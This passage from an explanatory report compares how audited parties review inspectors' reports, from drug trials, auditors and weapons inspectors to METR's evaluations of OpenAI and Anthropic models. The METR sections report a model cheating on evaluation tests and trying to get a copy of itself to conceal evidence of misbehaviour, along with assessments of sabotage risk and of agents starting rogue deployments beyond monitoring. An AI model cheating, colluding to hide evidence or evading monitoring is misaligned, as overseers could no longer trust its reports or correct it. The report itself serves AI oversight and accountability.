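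The evidence from universities is weaker still. Contract research organisations had won most of the industry's trial money before the editors' 2001 statement, which attributed this to lower costs and fewer "hassles". Publication terms may have been one of the hassles, but the figures don't show their effect separately from that of slow paperwork and high fees. Most US medical schools said in 2004 that they would refuse a sponsor's veto, but nobody appears to have measured whether those schools lost trials to more permissive ones.

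A university policy also has to reach the person who signs the contract, and UCSF's policy did not in Betty Dong's case. A model agreement, a standard contract that many institutions adopt together, could prevent such accidents and leave a sponsor with fewer permissive institutions to turn to. But there is no good evidence that model agreements reduced suppression, either.

Companies continued to fund prominent medical research, including 68% of the 600 heavily cited trials from after 2018 that Scimex describes. The leading journals introduced registration together, which gave companies little reason to switch journals. When JAMA alone adopted a stricter rule, companies still had two prestigious alternatives. An AI evaluator that alone refuses to give companies the right to approve its reports is in JAMA's position, and may lose work to a competitor that grants it.

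If all the leading evaluators refused together, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient evaluator, but they could still decline to be evaluated where the law allows it. Drug companies never had that option, because they need trials to get a drug approved. We therefore can't infer from their response to the reforms how many AI developers would still agree to be evaluated.

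## How do other inspectors let the inspected party respond?

Inspectors outside medicine have also had to decide how much say the inspected party gets before a report comes out. US government auditors follow the Yellow Book, a set of standards from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Stock analysts at US brokerage firms work under Rule 2241 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. EU law covers credit rating agencies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers the international inspectors who check that states aren't making chemical weapons. UK public inquiries, which ministers set up after disasters and scandals, must warn people before criticising them. The last case is a single project in which Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election.

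| System | What the inspected party sees | Time to respond | What it may object to | Who decides | Do readers see the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government audit | Draft report | A "reasonable period" | Anything | Auditor | Yes, in full or in summary |
| US stock research | Parts of the draft, without the summary, rating or price target | No fixed period | Facts | Brokerage firm | The rule doesn't require it |
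| EU credit rating | Main grounds for the rating | At least one full working day | Factual errors | Rating agency | No, but they learn whether the agency amended the rating |
| Chemical weapons, routine inspection | Final report | Up to 30 days after the inspection | Any finding | Inspectors | Yes, but the report is confidential |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | Draft final report | Not stated separately | Circulation of unrelated confidential data, and other wording | Inspectorate | Not required |
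| UK statutory inquiry | The proposed criticism and the evidence for it | Set by the chair, often one to three weeks | The criticism | Chair | No |
| Meta election studies | Research papers | Not stated | Confidential or personal data | Meta for such data, the academics for the rest | No |

In all of these systems, the inspected party can comment on the report but has no right to approve it. The inspector decides what to change, although Meta could remove confidential data itself. The systems differ much more in how much of the draft the inspected party sees and whether readers learn what it objected to.

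### How much of the draft to show

Government auditors share the most with the party they inspect. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* tells auditors to seek comments on their findings, conclusions and recommendations, on the grounds that this makes a report fairer and more complete. Officials can therefore dispute the auditor's judgement as well as correct factual errors.

Stock analysts may show a company much less. A brokerage firm often has bankers who want the company's business, and a company that saw a "sell" rating in advance could press those bankers to get it changed. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* therefore allows a company to review a draft only to verify facts. The sections it receives can't include the research summary, the rating or the price target, and the firm's lawyers or compliance staff must have the complete draft first. If the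 analysts then want to change the rating or target, they must give a written justification and get written authorisation. The firm must keep the drafts for three years.

FINRA tightened these terms in 2015. An earlier rule had let firms tell a company that its rating was about to change, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research* (2015), and the new rule dropped that permission. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* explains that the new rule also ended an exception that let the firm's own bankers check drafts for accuracy. FINRA evidently thought it too risky to let people who earn fees from the company check even the facts.

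Credit rating agencies in the EU must tell the rated company the main grounds for a rating at least one full working day before publication, and during the company's working hours (EUR-Lex, 2024). An earlier version of the regulation required 12 hours' notice, which could have passed overnight. The company may use the day to point out factual errors. One day is enough to spot a wrong debt figure but leaves little time to organise a campaign against the rating.

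An AI developer would probably need more than a day to check a technical report on its own systems. The FINRA approach is easier to apply to AI audits. An evaluator could show a developer the model configuration it used and the results of each test, but hold back the overall judgement. In the opening example, the developer could say whether the monitor was down for maintenance that day without seeing how harshly the report describes the failure. Separating the facts from the conclusions would be harder in a report that is mostly judgement, since both may be in the same paragraph.

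Factual review can bias a report even when every correction is right. A company has good reason to report errors that hurt it but little reason to report errors in its favour. If a draft contains five of each and the company points out only the five that hurt it, the corrected report will be more favourable than the truth. GAO's guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that auditors show drafts to "others" as well as to the audited body. An AI evaluator could rarely do this with confidential material, so it would have to look for errors in the company's favour itself.

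### What readers learn about the objection

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, requires auditors to include officials' written comments in the report, either in full or in summary. If the comments were only oral, the auditors summarise them and let the officials check the summary. Auditors must change the report if they find an objection valid and well supported, and if they disagree with it, they must explain why in the report. Officials can't delay publication by refusing to comment, because the auditors may publish anyway and say that they received no comments. This is the current edition, and it applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

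This arrangement would have given the makers of Synthroid and Remune a public reply without holding up either study. However, GAO treats factual corrections and editorial points as "technical comments", and auditors don't have to mention that they received any. A reader can therefore see the argument over a conclusion without knowing which facts changed before publication.

The EU's rule on credit ratings requires each rating to indicate whether the agency showed it to the rated company and then amended it before issue. Readers don't learn what the company objected to or what the rating was before the change. Still, a company would attract attention if its ratings regularly changed after it saw them.

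The same regulation also deals with companies that shop for a good rating. An agency must publish information on every company or debt instrument submitted to it for an initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer buys a final one. Investors can then see that an agency looked at a bond and that no rating followed. This exposes the contacts that must stay secret for selective disclosure to work in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. Announcing an AI evaluation at the start similarly prevents it from being dropped unnoticed. FINRA has a similar rule for analysts. A firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers and give a final rating or, if a final report is impracticable, explain why it is stopping.

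UK inquiries are far more secretive about objections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025) says that someone facing criticism receives a letter setting out the criticism, the facts behind it and the evidence for those facts. Until the relevant report is published, recipients may tell only their lawyers and a few others, such as a line manager, that they have received a letter. The inquiry considers their response but won't discuss whether it will change the criticism. This secrecy protects people from allegations that the chair may later drop, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether a mild passage was originally harsher.

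### Keeping secrets out without losing the finding

Chemical weapons inspectors visit working factories and military sites, where they see things that a state can legitimately keep secret. Within 24 hours of finishing a routine inspection, they give the site's representatives their preliminary findings in writing. A representative countersigns the document, but only to show that the state has taken notice of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* then require the inspectors to write a factual report within ten days and annex any comments the state makes promptly. The report describes how well the state cooperated, and inspectors may attach dissenting observations. The report is confidential, so the state's reply reaches the inspectorate but not the public.

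Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are more adversarial. One state accuses another of breaking the treaty and names a site, and the accused state may have only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the inspectorate to give the accused state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The state can then identify "information and data not related to chemical weapons" that it considers too confidential to circulate outside the inspectorate. The inspectorate adopts the state's proposed changes wherever possible, but decides which to adopt "using its own discretion".

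By then, a finding is hard to suppress. The inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base, and the inspectorate's director promptly passes it to the accusing state and the treaty's Executive Council. Other governments could therefore notice if the final report left out something important.

Most of the treaty's protections for sensitive information apply before anyone writes a report. At a challenged site, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for particular banned chemicals or their traces, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not being used for the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into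 a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach of the treaty. The final report must assess how much access the inspectors got and how far this let them do their job.

An evaluator could adapt some of this to AI by running an agreed test on confidential logs and taking away only the number of failures. The treaty's dividing line is harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can leave out a pharmaceutical recipe because it has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but the confidential details of how a developer's monitoring software works may be the evidence that it failed.

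By 2021, no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure had not been tested under pressure. A government accused of hiding weapons might interpret "every reasonable effort" very differently from its accuser.

The Yellow Book standards have a simpler method for public reports, summarised in Deschutes County's training slides, *GAGAS Chapter 9*. Auditors who leave out confidential information must disclose the omission and consider whether it could distort the results or conceal improper actions. The disclosure resembles a redaction statement, and a good redaction statement would also include the auditor's conclusion about distortion and concealment. Auditors may also issue two versions of a report.

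### Does a chance to respond soften or delay a report?

Britain has the most evidence on this because its politicians have complained for years about late inquiries. Showing people a criticism before publishing it is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who twice went to court over an official report on his conduct and lost both times. The Inquiry Rules 2006 made it compulsory for inquiries under the Inquiries Act. Many other official reviews do it voluntarily, largely to avoid similar lawsuits.

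Andrew Green, a barrister, reviewed the practice of letting people respond to criticism before an official report is published. He did the review for Parliament in 2016 and discussed the results in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Thirteen people who had written official reports gave him evidence, and 12 of them had used the process. Ten of the 12 found it generally helpful, for example in correcting factual errors. Green saw little sign that the people criticised or their lawyers used it to negotiate weaker criticism.

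This evidence for factual review is encouraging but not strong. It comes from the report authors themselves, who may not notice or admit that they gave way. Green had also written such a report himself and liked the process. Nobody compared drafts with final versions. The authors also had little to fear from the people they criticised, whereas an AI evaluator may want the same company to invite it back.

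In six financial reports for which Green had figures, people had between one and three weeks to respond, and he thought 21 days was generally enough. Of the ten financial reports he examined, only the official report on the collapse of the bank HBOS was disproportionately delayed. The process held up its publication by 14 months.

The regulators writing the HBOS report showed people extracts from the draft without the underlying documents, and then had to release 71 documents to some of them on request. This first round drew about 1,425 comments. Some criticisms became stronger as a result, so the regulators had to give the people concerned another chance to reply. Green suspected that the real mistake had come earlier, when the regulators interviewed witnesses without showing them enough of the evidence, but he couldn't be confident because he had not audited the inquiry.

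Other chairs have had worse experiences than his average suggests. Robert Francis, who led the inquiry into poor hospital care in Mid Staffordshire, said that the compulsory letters added at least six months and were not worth the time and cost. According to Patterson's *Chilcot delays*, Sir John Chilcot blamed Maxwellisation for much of the delay to the Iraq War report.

Emma Ireton of Nottingham Law School gave a good explanation in 2025 of why experienced people disagree about the letters. Some inquiries interview witnesses and put the damaging evidence to them then. Those witnesses have already answered by the time there is a draft, so a letter mostly repeats the exercise. Lord Penrose, who investigated the troubled insurer Equitable Life, found the letters "generally of no use whatsoever" because everyone's position was already known from lawsuits. Other inquiries, including the one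 on Covid-19, ask witnesses to send in their own statements. Witnesses then leave out what doesn't help them, and may not have to address it until they get a warning letter.

Ireton would let chairs decide who needs a letter. New Zealand already does something similar. It requires only that a person knew about the matters behind an adverse finding and had a chance to respond at some point in the inquiry. Committees and reviewers have proposed changes in Britain since 2014. In March 2026 the government was still promising a handbook for inquiry staff "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026).

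Ireton's argument is a reason for an AI evaluator working inside a company to raise a suspected failure with the engineers immediately. The final review could then be short, because the company would already have had time to answer. But the company would also have more time to prepare its lawyers or, if it acted in bad faith, to tamper with the evidence.

Whoever commissioned a report can also demand a late review. An independent panel spent eight years examining how the police had handled the murder of Daniel Morgan, a private detective. 2 Hare Court's *Daniel Morgan Inquiry* (2021) says that the Home Secretary, whose department had set up the panel, made a "last minute, unexpected and unnecessary demand" to review the report before publication, which delayed it further. This is one side's account, since 2 Hare Court is the chambers of the panel's lawyer. The published report found institutional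 corruption in the Metropolitan Police.

### Meta's election studies

The academics who worked with Meta were in much the same position as an AI evaluator. Only Meta had the data they needed, and it had no legal duty to share it.

Facebook (2020) published terms, generous for the time, for a study with outside academics. The company could review papers ("not approve or reject" them) and remove confidential or personal information. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. Facebook paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. Both sides wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before starting, so that readers could later check whether they had reported everything.

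This pre-registration was weaker than drug trial registration in one respect, because the plans stayed under embargo until the results came out. If a study had never been published, its plan might not have become public either, and readers could have missed its absence. The project was famous enough that people would probably have noticed a missing study, but a smaller project would not have that protection.

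Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and publish an account of it. He watched about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained this verdict in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

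Wagner objected mainly to Meta's control over what the academics could test and how they could use its data, rather than to its review of finished papers. The academics had the final say over research design, interpretation and framing. But Meta could refuse a request on legal or privacy grounds, and it wouldn't let them test newly invented features that might reduce polarisation. It also kept the raw data, so the academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but could not work on the users' data themselves.

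They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team wanted network data, which shows who is connected to whom, but understood that it wasn't available. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used this data and that another team in the project was doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. An evaluator with full control over the text could still publish an incomplete report because the company didn't mention relevant data.

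Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The first headlines in 2023 then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. The recommendation could have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner did not claim to know Meta's motive.

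Because Meta knew the results in advance, it also had a chance to shape the news. It wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, before the papers came out, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. When Clegg published the statement, he wrote that the findings added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal Science both thought he went too far. Even advance notice, the mildest form of pre-release review, can therefore affect what the public believes about a report if the company speaks first.

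The academics largely accepted Wagner's criticism. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that those involved said the project had shown the huge value of making such data available, but warned that future collaborations should not copy its model. These views are compatible. The studies needed Meta's cooperation, and Wagner mostly found that the company had kept its promises, as the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* notes.

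They also took much longer than planned. Facebook had expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but the first four appeared in July 2023. Another, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), came out as a working paper nearly five years after the project began. The team was preparing 17 papers, so the delay may not have come from Meta's review.

### Which inspectors can insist on access?

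Chemical weapons inspectors have the clearest right to enter. In routine inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them "unimpeded access" to the site, and they choose what to examine. Countries write this into their own law. The UK did so in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which its energy department, DESNZ, enforces. In a challenge inspection, the two sides negotiate the details of access, and the state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Meanwhile, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in case someone tries to remove evidence.

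Government auditors usually have a legal right to see the records of the bodies they audit. A UK statutory inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and testify, but it can't search a building. The Daniel Morgan panel couldn't compel anyone to do either, because ministers had not set it up under the Inquiries Act. The chambers of the panel's lawyer blamed the police for the years the panel took to finish.

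Analysts and rating agencies can't demand access to a company, but they don't need its permission to publish. An analyst can work from public accounts, and EU law allows for "unsolicited" credit ratings, which the company never asked for. The law also requires an agency to say whether it was satisfied with the information it had, and not to issue a rating if the data are too poor to support a credible one. A company that refuses to cooperate may get a less informed report, or occasionally none, but it has no contract it can use to suppress one.

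Most AI evaluators have neither of these advantages when they examine a company's internal systems. Giving them the last word on their reports, as these other inspection systems do, would not stop a developer from keeping them out or choosing what they see. EU law now requires audits of large online platforms, but the academics in Meta's project relied only on the company's agreement.

An earlier Facebook research programme had a partial substitute for a right of access. It was run through Social Science One, which arranged for academics to use the company's data. Under Social Science One's *Facebook Project FAQ*, Facebook could reject a publication only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the academics in charge had "the legal right, and indeed the obligation, to report this publicly". Facebook could still refuse requests for data, and the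 academics could report a refusal only if they knew what data to ask for.

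## What review rights have AI evaluators accepted?

Outside scrutiny of AI products began with hiring software, and the audited companies had some influence over it. In 2021 researchers at Northeastern University published an audit of pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants, with pymetrics employees among the authors. Rasmussen and colleagues treated company co-authorship of drug trials as an indirect approval right. A company also has little need to edit an audit if it can describe the results selectively. In January 2021 HireVue, which sold assessments based on video interviews, announced the results of an audit it had commissioned. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it covered one narrow use of the product, so it couldn't support HireVue's broader claims of fairness.

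Evaluations of the most capable models are better documented, mainly because METR has published so much about its own terms. METR lists 15 reports on what AI models can do, dated March 2023 to September 2026. It worked with the developer on 12 of them and without the developer on the other three, which cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR takes no payment for this work, so developers influence it mostly through the contract and their control over access. METR's terms have improved since 2025, though not steadily.

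### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed the text. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

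An outside evaluator usually can't see how a developer trained a model, so METR uses the checklist to ask the developer to confirm, for example, that training gave the model no incentive to hide its reasoning. METR doesn't independently verify the answers, and a false one could undermine the whole evaluation.

In the November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, readers can't check one of METR's conclusions because the information behind it is confidential. METR estimated that by April 2026, in the worst case, OpenAI's models might be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours, succeeding half the time. It treated 20 hours as a safe upper limit. In the published table of OpenAI's assurances, the entry for this limit discloses only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions. After seeing that information, METR considered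 the limit justified.

OpenAI's involvement also made that report more accurate. On 12 November it warned METR that a bug might have affected the model and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR did so, sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on 14 November and published on 19 November. An evaluator without the company's help might have published the faulty results.

METR put a "note on independence" at the top of the report, a kind of disclosure that few drug-trial articles made. In it, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval". A footnote described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said it had made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended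 on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

The reliability of an informal understanding depends on the people who made it. Betty Dong signed her contract with Flint, which wanted her study, but Boots enforced the contract after buying Flint. A change of management or a sufficiently damaging finding could likewise lead an AI developer to enforce its contract with an evaluator.

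On the day METR published that report, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One contract lets an assessor publish research based on its work only if the text discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore confidential as soon as the assessor makes it, even if OpenAI supplied only access.

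Much of this protection ends when OpenAI releases the model, because the excerpt defines a model as non-public only if the public can't use that version on the proposed publication date. The protection continues for early versions that OpenAI never releases and for special versions without the usual safeguards, which can be the most revealing to test. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but newer models will probably have replaced the tested one by then. One excerpt also makes the contract's own terms confidential, so an assessor might not even be able to explain the restrictions without OpenAI's consent.

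OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and individual contracts may differ. METR, for instance, said it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, which is looser than needing approval for every publication. Before publication, OpenAI also reviewed Apollo Research's report on o1 and a GPT-5 assessment by Irregular, another outside evaluator. OpenAI describes its work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart separately from these assessments, so the excerpts may not apply to government institutes.

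OpenAI still had its approval right when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although a larger METR project had dispensed with such approval a month earlier. METR (2026) attached almost the same note on independence. The report still included unfavourable findings. Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither estimate robust. METR also disclosed incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

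OpenAI approved all of this, which is good evidence that its reviewers weren't insisting on a favourable report. It's weaker evidence of how they would handle a finding that threatened a product launch, because METR judged overall that Sol did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and it called the company's detection of the misbehaviour reassuring.

METR argued for accepting these terms because developers need to be able to share technical details in confidence. It also wanted to try out the content and mechanics of outside evaluation before dealing with the extra friction of formal oversight. That was reasonable for a pilot, provided readers noticed the warning about independence.

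### Commenting on a company's own redactions

In October 2025 METR and Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which Anthropic wrote the report and METR reviewed it. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training of later models. It gave METR the full draft and the redacted version, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

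METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four criteria: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained models, how its models differed between generations, and the state of some internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

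METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise two that affected whether the report's argument worked. One concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and the other how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing used for training and some details of the differences between the two Opus models. This told readers what kind of evidence METR had relied on, though the information itself stayed secret.

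Criticism can also disappear during such a review without anyone suppressing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had resolved some of the earlier issues by changing its report, and some of the issues in the published version were new. A review should lead to such changes, but even though METR published the counts, readers of the final report can't see how overconfident its first draft may have been.

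METR used the same four criteria in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw the unredacted original (METR, 2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to five passages that were not public. The disadvantage of all these reviews is that the company chooses the argument and the evaluator responds to it. An evaluator writing from scratch might start with a risk the company never raised.

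### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR controlled the text of the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. For the report, METR assessed from 16 February to 16 March whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored agents.

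METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR used the approved facts and public evidence to write the public report. No company had the right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication, explicitly as notice. In response to their comments, METR made small corrections and added some information.

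Suppose METR had found the monitoring failure from the opening example during this pilot. The developer would have read about it in its private report and could have refused to let METR publish the incident, or allowed publication only if METR didn't name the company. METR could still have publicly concluded that monitoring at these companies was unreliable, but it might have had to leave out its best evidence.

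A developer could also withdraw silently until it had approved the disclosure of any non-public information. Companies gave that approval after METR had written the private reports, so a company could see how bad its results were before deciding whether to stay. This made publication bias possible, although there is no evidence that any company withdrew. The four named participants stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

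The companies may have found it easier to stay because the report was about the industry as a whole. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities. This probably made participation less risky, but a customer or regulator who wanted to know which developer had the weakest monitoring would have learned little.

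METR acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator with no relationship to protect might drop such claims too. But if an evaluator applies this test mainly to criticism, flattering claims can get into the report on weaker evidence, and the report will lean towards the companies even if every sentence in it is defensible.

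### The redaction statement

METR opened the report with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. If the companies had redacted something important, METR could have qualified the statement or added a note at the relevant place.

METR decided for itself what counted as important and called this a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that it had not qualified the statement when companies removed some interesting supporting details. In the earlier example of 20 tests, deleting three of the monitor's four failures would clearly call for a qualification, because the reported failure rate would be wrong. Deleting the log of one especially alarming failure might not, because the rate would stay the same. But reading that log might be what persuades a legislator to take the problem seriously.

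A redaction statement also can't make up for evidence that a company never provided or criticism that the evaluator chose to leave out. The unflattering claims that METR dropped were not redactions, so a redaction statement alone would not have revealed them. Readers know about them only because METR chose to mention them in a footnote.

METR has since asked for the right to disclose more about redactions. Under the approach to working with companies that it published in October 2026, it may disclose whether a company used its redaction rights at all and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. In the pilot, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers could not tell a report with many minor cuts from one with none. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)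 applied the newer terms, although Anthropic could still remove any non-public information from it.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR also published a proposal for what future assessments should cover. They would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, whether the developer's agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI was speeding up the developer's own research. If a developer publicly agrees to these questions and the report leaves any unanswered, readers can ask why, much as they can when a trial reports a different outcome from the one it registered.

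Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October 2026. It had committed to outside assessment the month before, and had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams had. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

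METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

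Anthropic can require redactions only for information in several narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Dmytro Sizov, 2026) gives three examples from the company's announcement: customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained. This right is stronger than a redaction statement alone, because an evaluator can call a redaction unreasonable even if its conclusions didn't depend on the redacted information.

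| Arrangement | What the company could remove | What it could block | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model evaluations, November 2025 and June 2026 | Confidential information | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had to approve the text, and that its review had not changed the conclusions or tone |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | Nothing in the public report, but it could withdraw silently at an earlier stage | Whether removed material was important to the conclusions |
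| Employee-like access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Nothing | What kind of redactions Anthropic made and whether METR thinks they were justified |

Under the October terms, Anthropic would have trouble removing the monitoring failure described in the opening example, because an agent's internal logs are not normally customer data, privileged advice or a description of a model's design. But the privilege category could grow. If lawyers direct the company's investigation of an incident, the company may be able to claim privilege over the resulting documents. Much will depend on who decides whether a disputed passage fits a category.

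The public announcement also makes a silent exit much harder. But unless METR announced each investigation at the start, readers might not notice if it investigated an incident and published nothing about it.

Other evaluators want similar access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for it partly because many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't learn about from the finished model alone. Apollo Research has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. The case for deeper access is strong, but an evaluator with more access also handles more confidential material, so the wording of the redaction clause matters more.

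### Can METR check Anthropic?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks better terms would not solve the main problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) came out a month before Anthropic published its terms. It responds to Dario Amodei, who had committed to embedding evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it.

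Gyges also argues that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Curi (2026) reports similar complaints about outside evaluators in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and a lead outside investigator of an OpenAI incident was married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

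A further objection concerns money. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits that it is impossible to prove the suspicion that this money was always meant for METR.

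METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones, but it confirms that it uses a significant amount of free model access. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. It also has many other donors, including foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months to August 2026. The RAND money looks fairly small next to that.

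The social ties are harder to address, because disclosing a friendship doesn't stop it from influencing what someone writes. METR has acknowledged a similar influence from its working relationships. According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials usually defend these ties by saying that the research community is small and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. These are good reasons to hire such people, but they do little to justify letting them assess their former employer or close friends.

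Anthropic's own standard of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity requirement more easily than the operational one, since its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment. Anthropic accepts this arrangement because outsiders can judge its confidential evidence only from inside the company.

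METR's size is a simpler problem. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic. METR's website now names 27 technical staff, so the team is not as tiny as Gyges suggests, but six embedded people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does. If they find no serious problem, there may still be one in the parts they did not examine.

Gyges wanted Anthropic to give an established auditor enforceable powers beyond a right to publish. The October terms improve METR's right to publish but don't make its access permanent. Henry Papadatos, the executive director of the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency by AI companies was good but depended only on their goodwill. Expelling METR after an unfavourable report would now embarrass Anthropic, because so many people know the team is there. Anthropic could more easily let the arrangement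 lapse a few months later and invite a different evaluator.

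## What did company review change in two AI reports of 2026?

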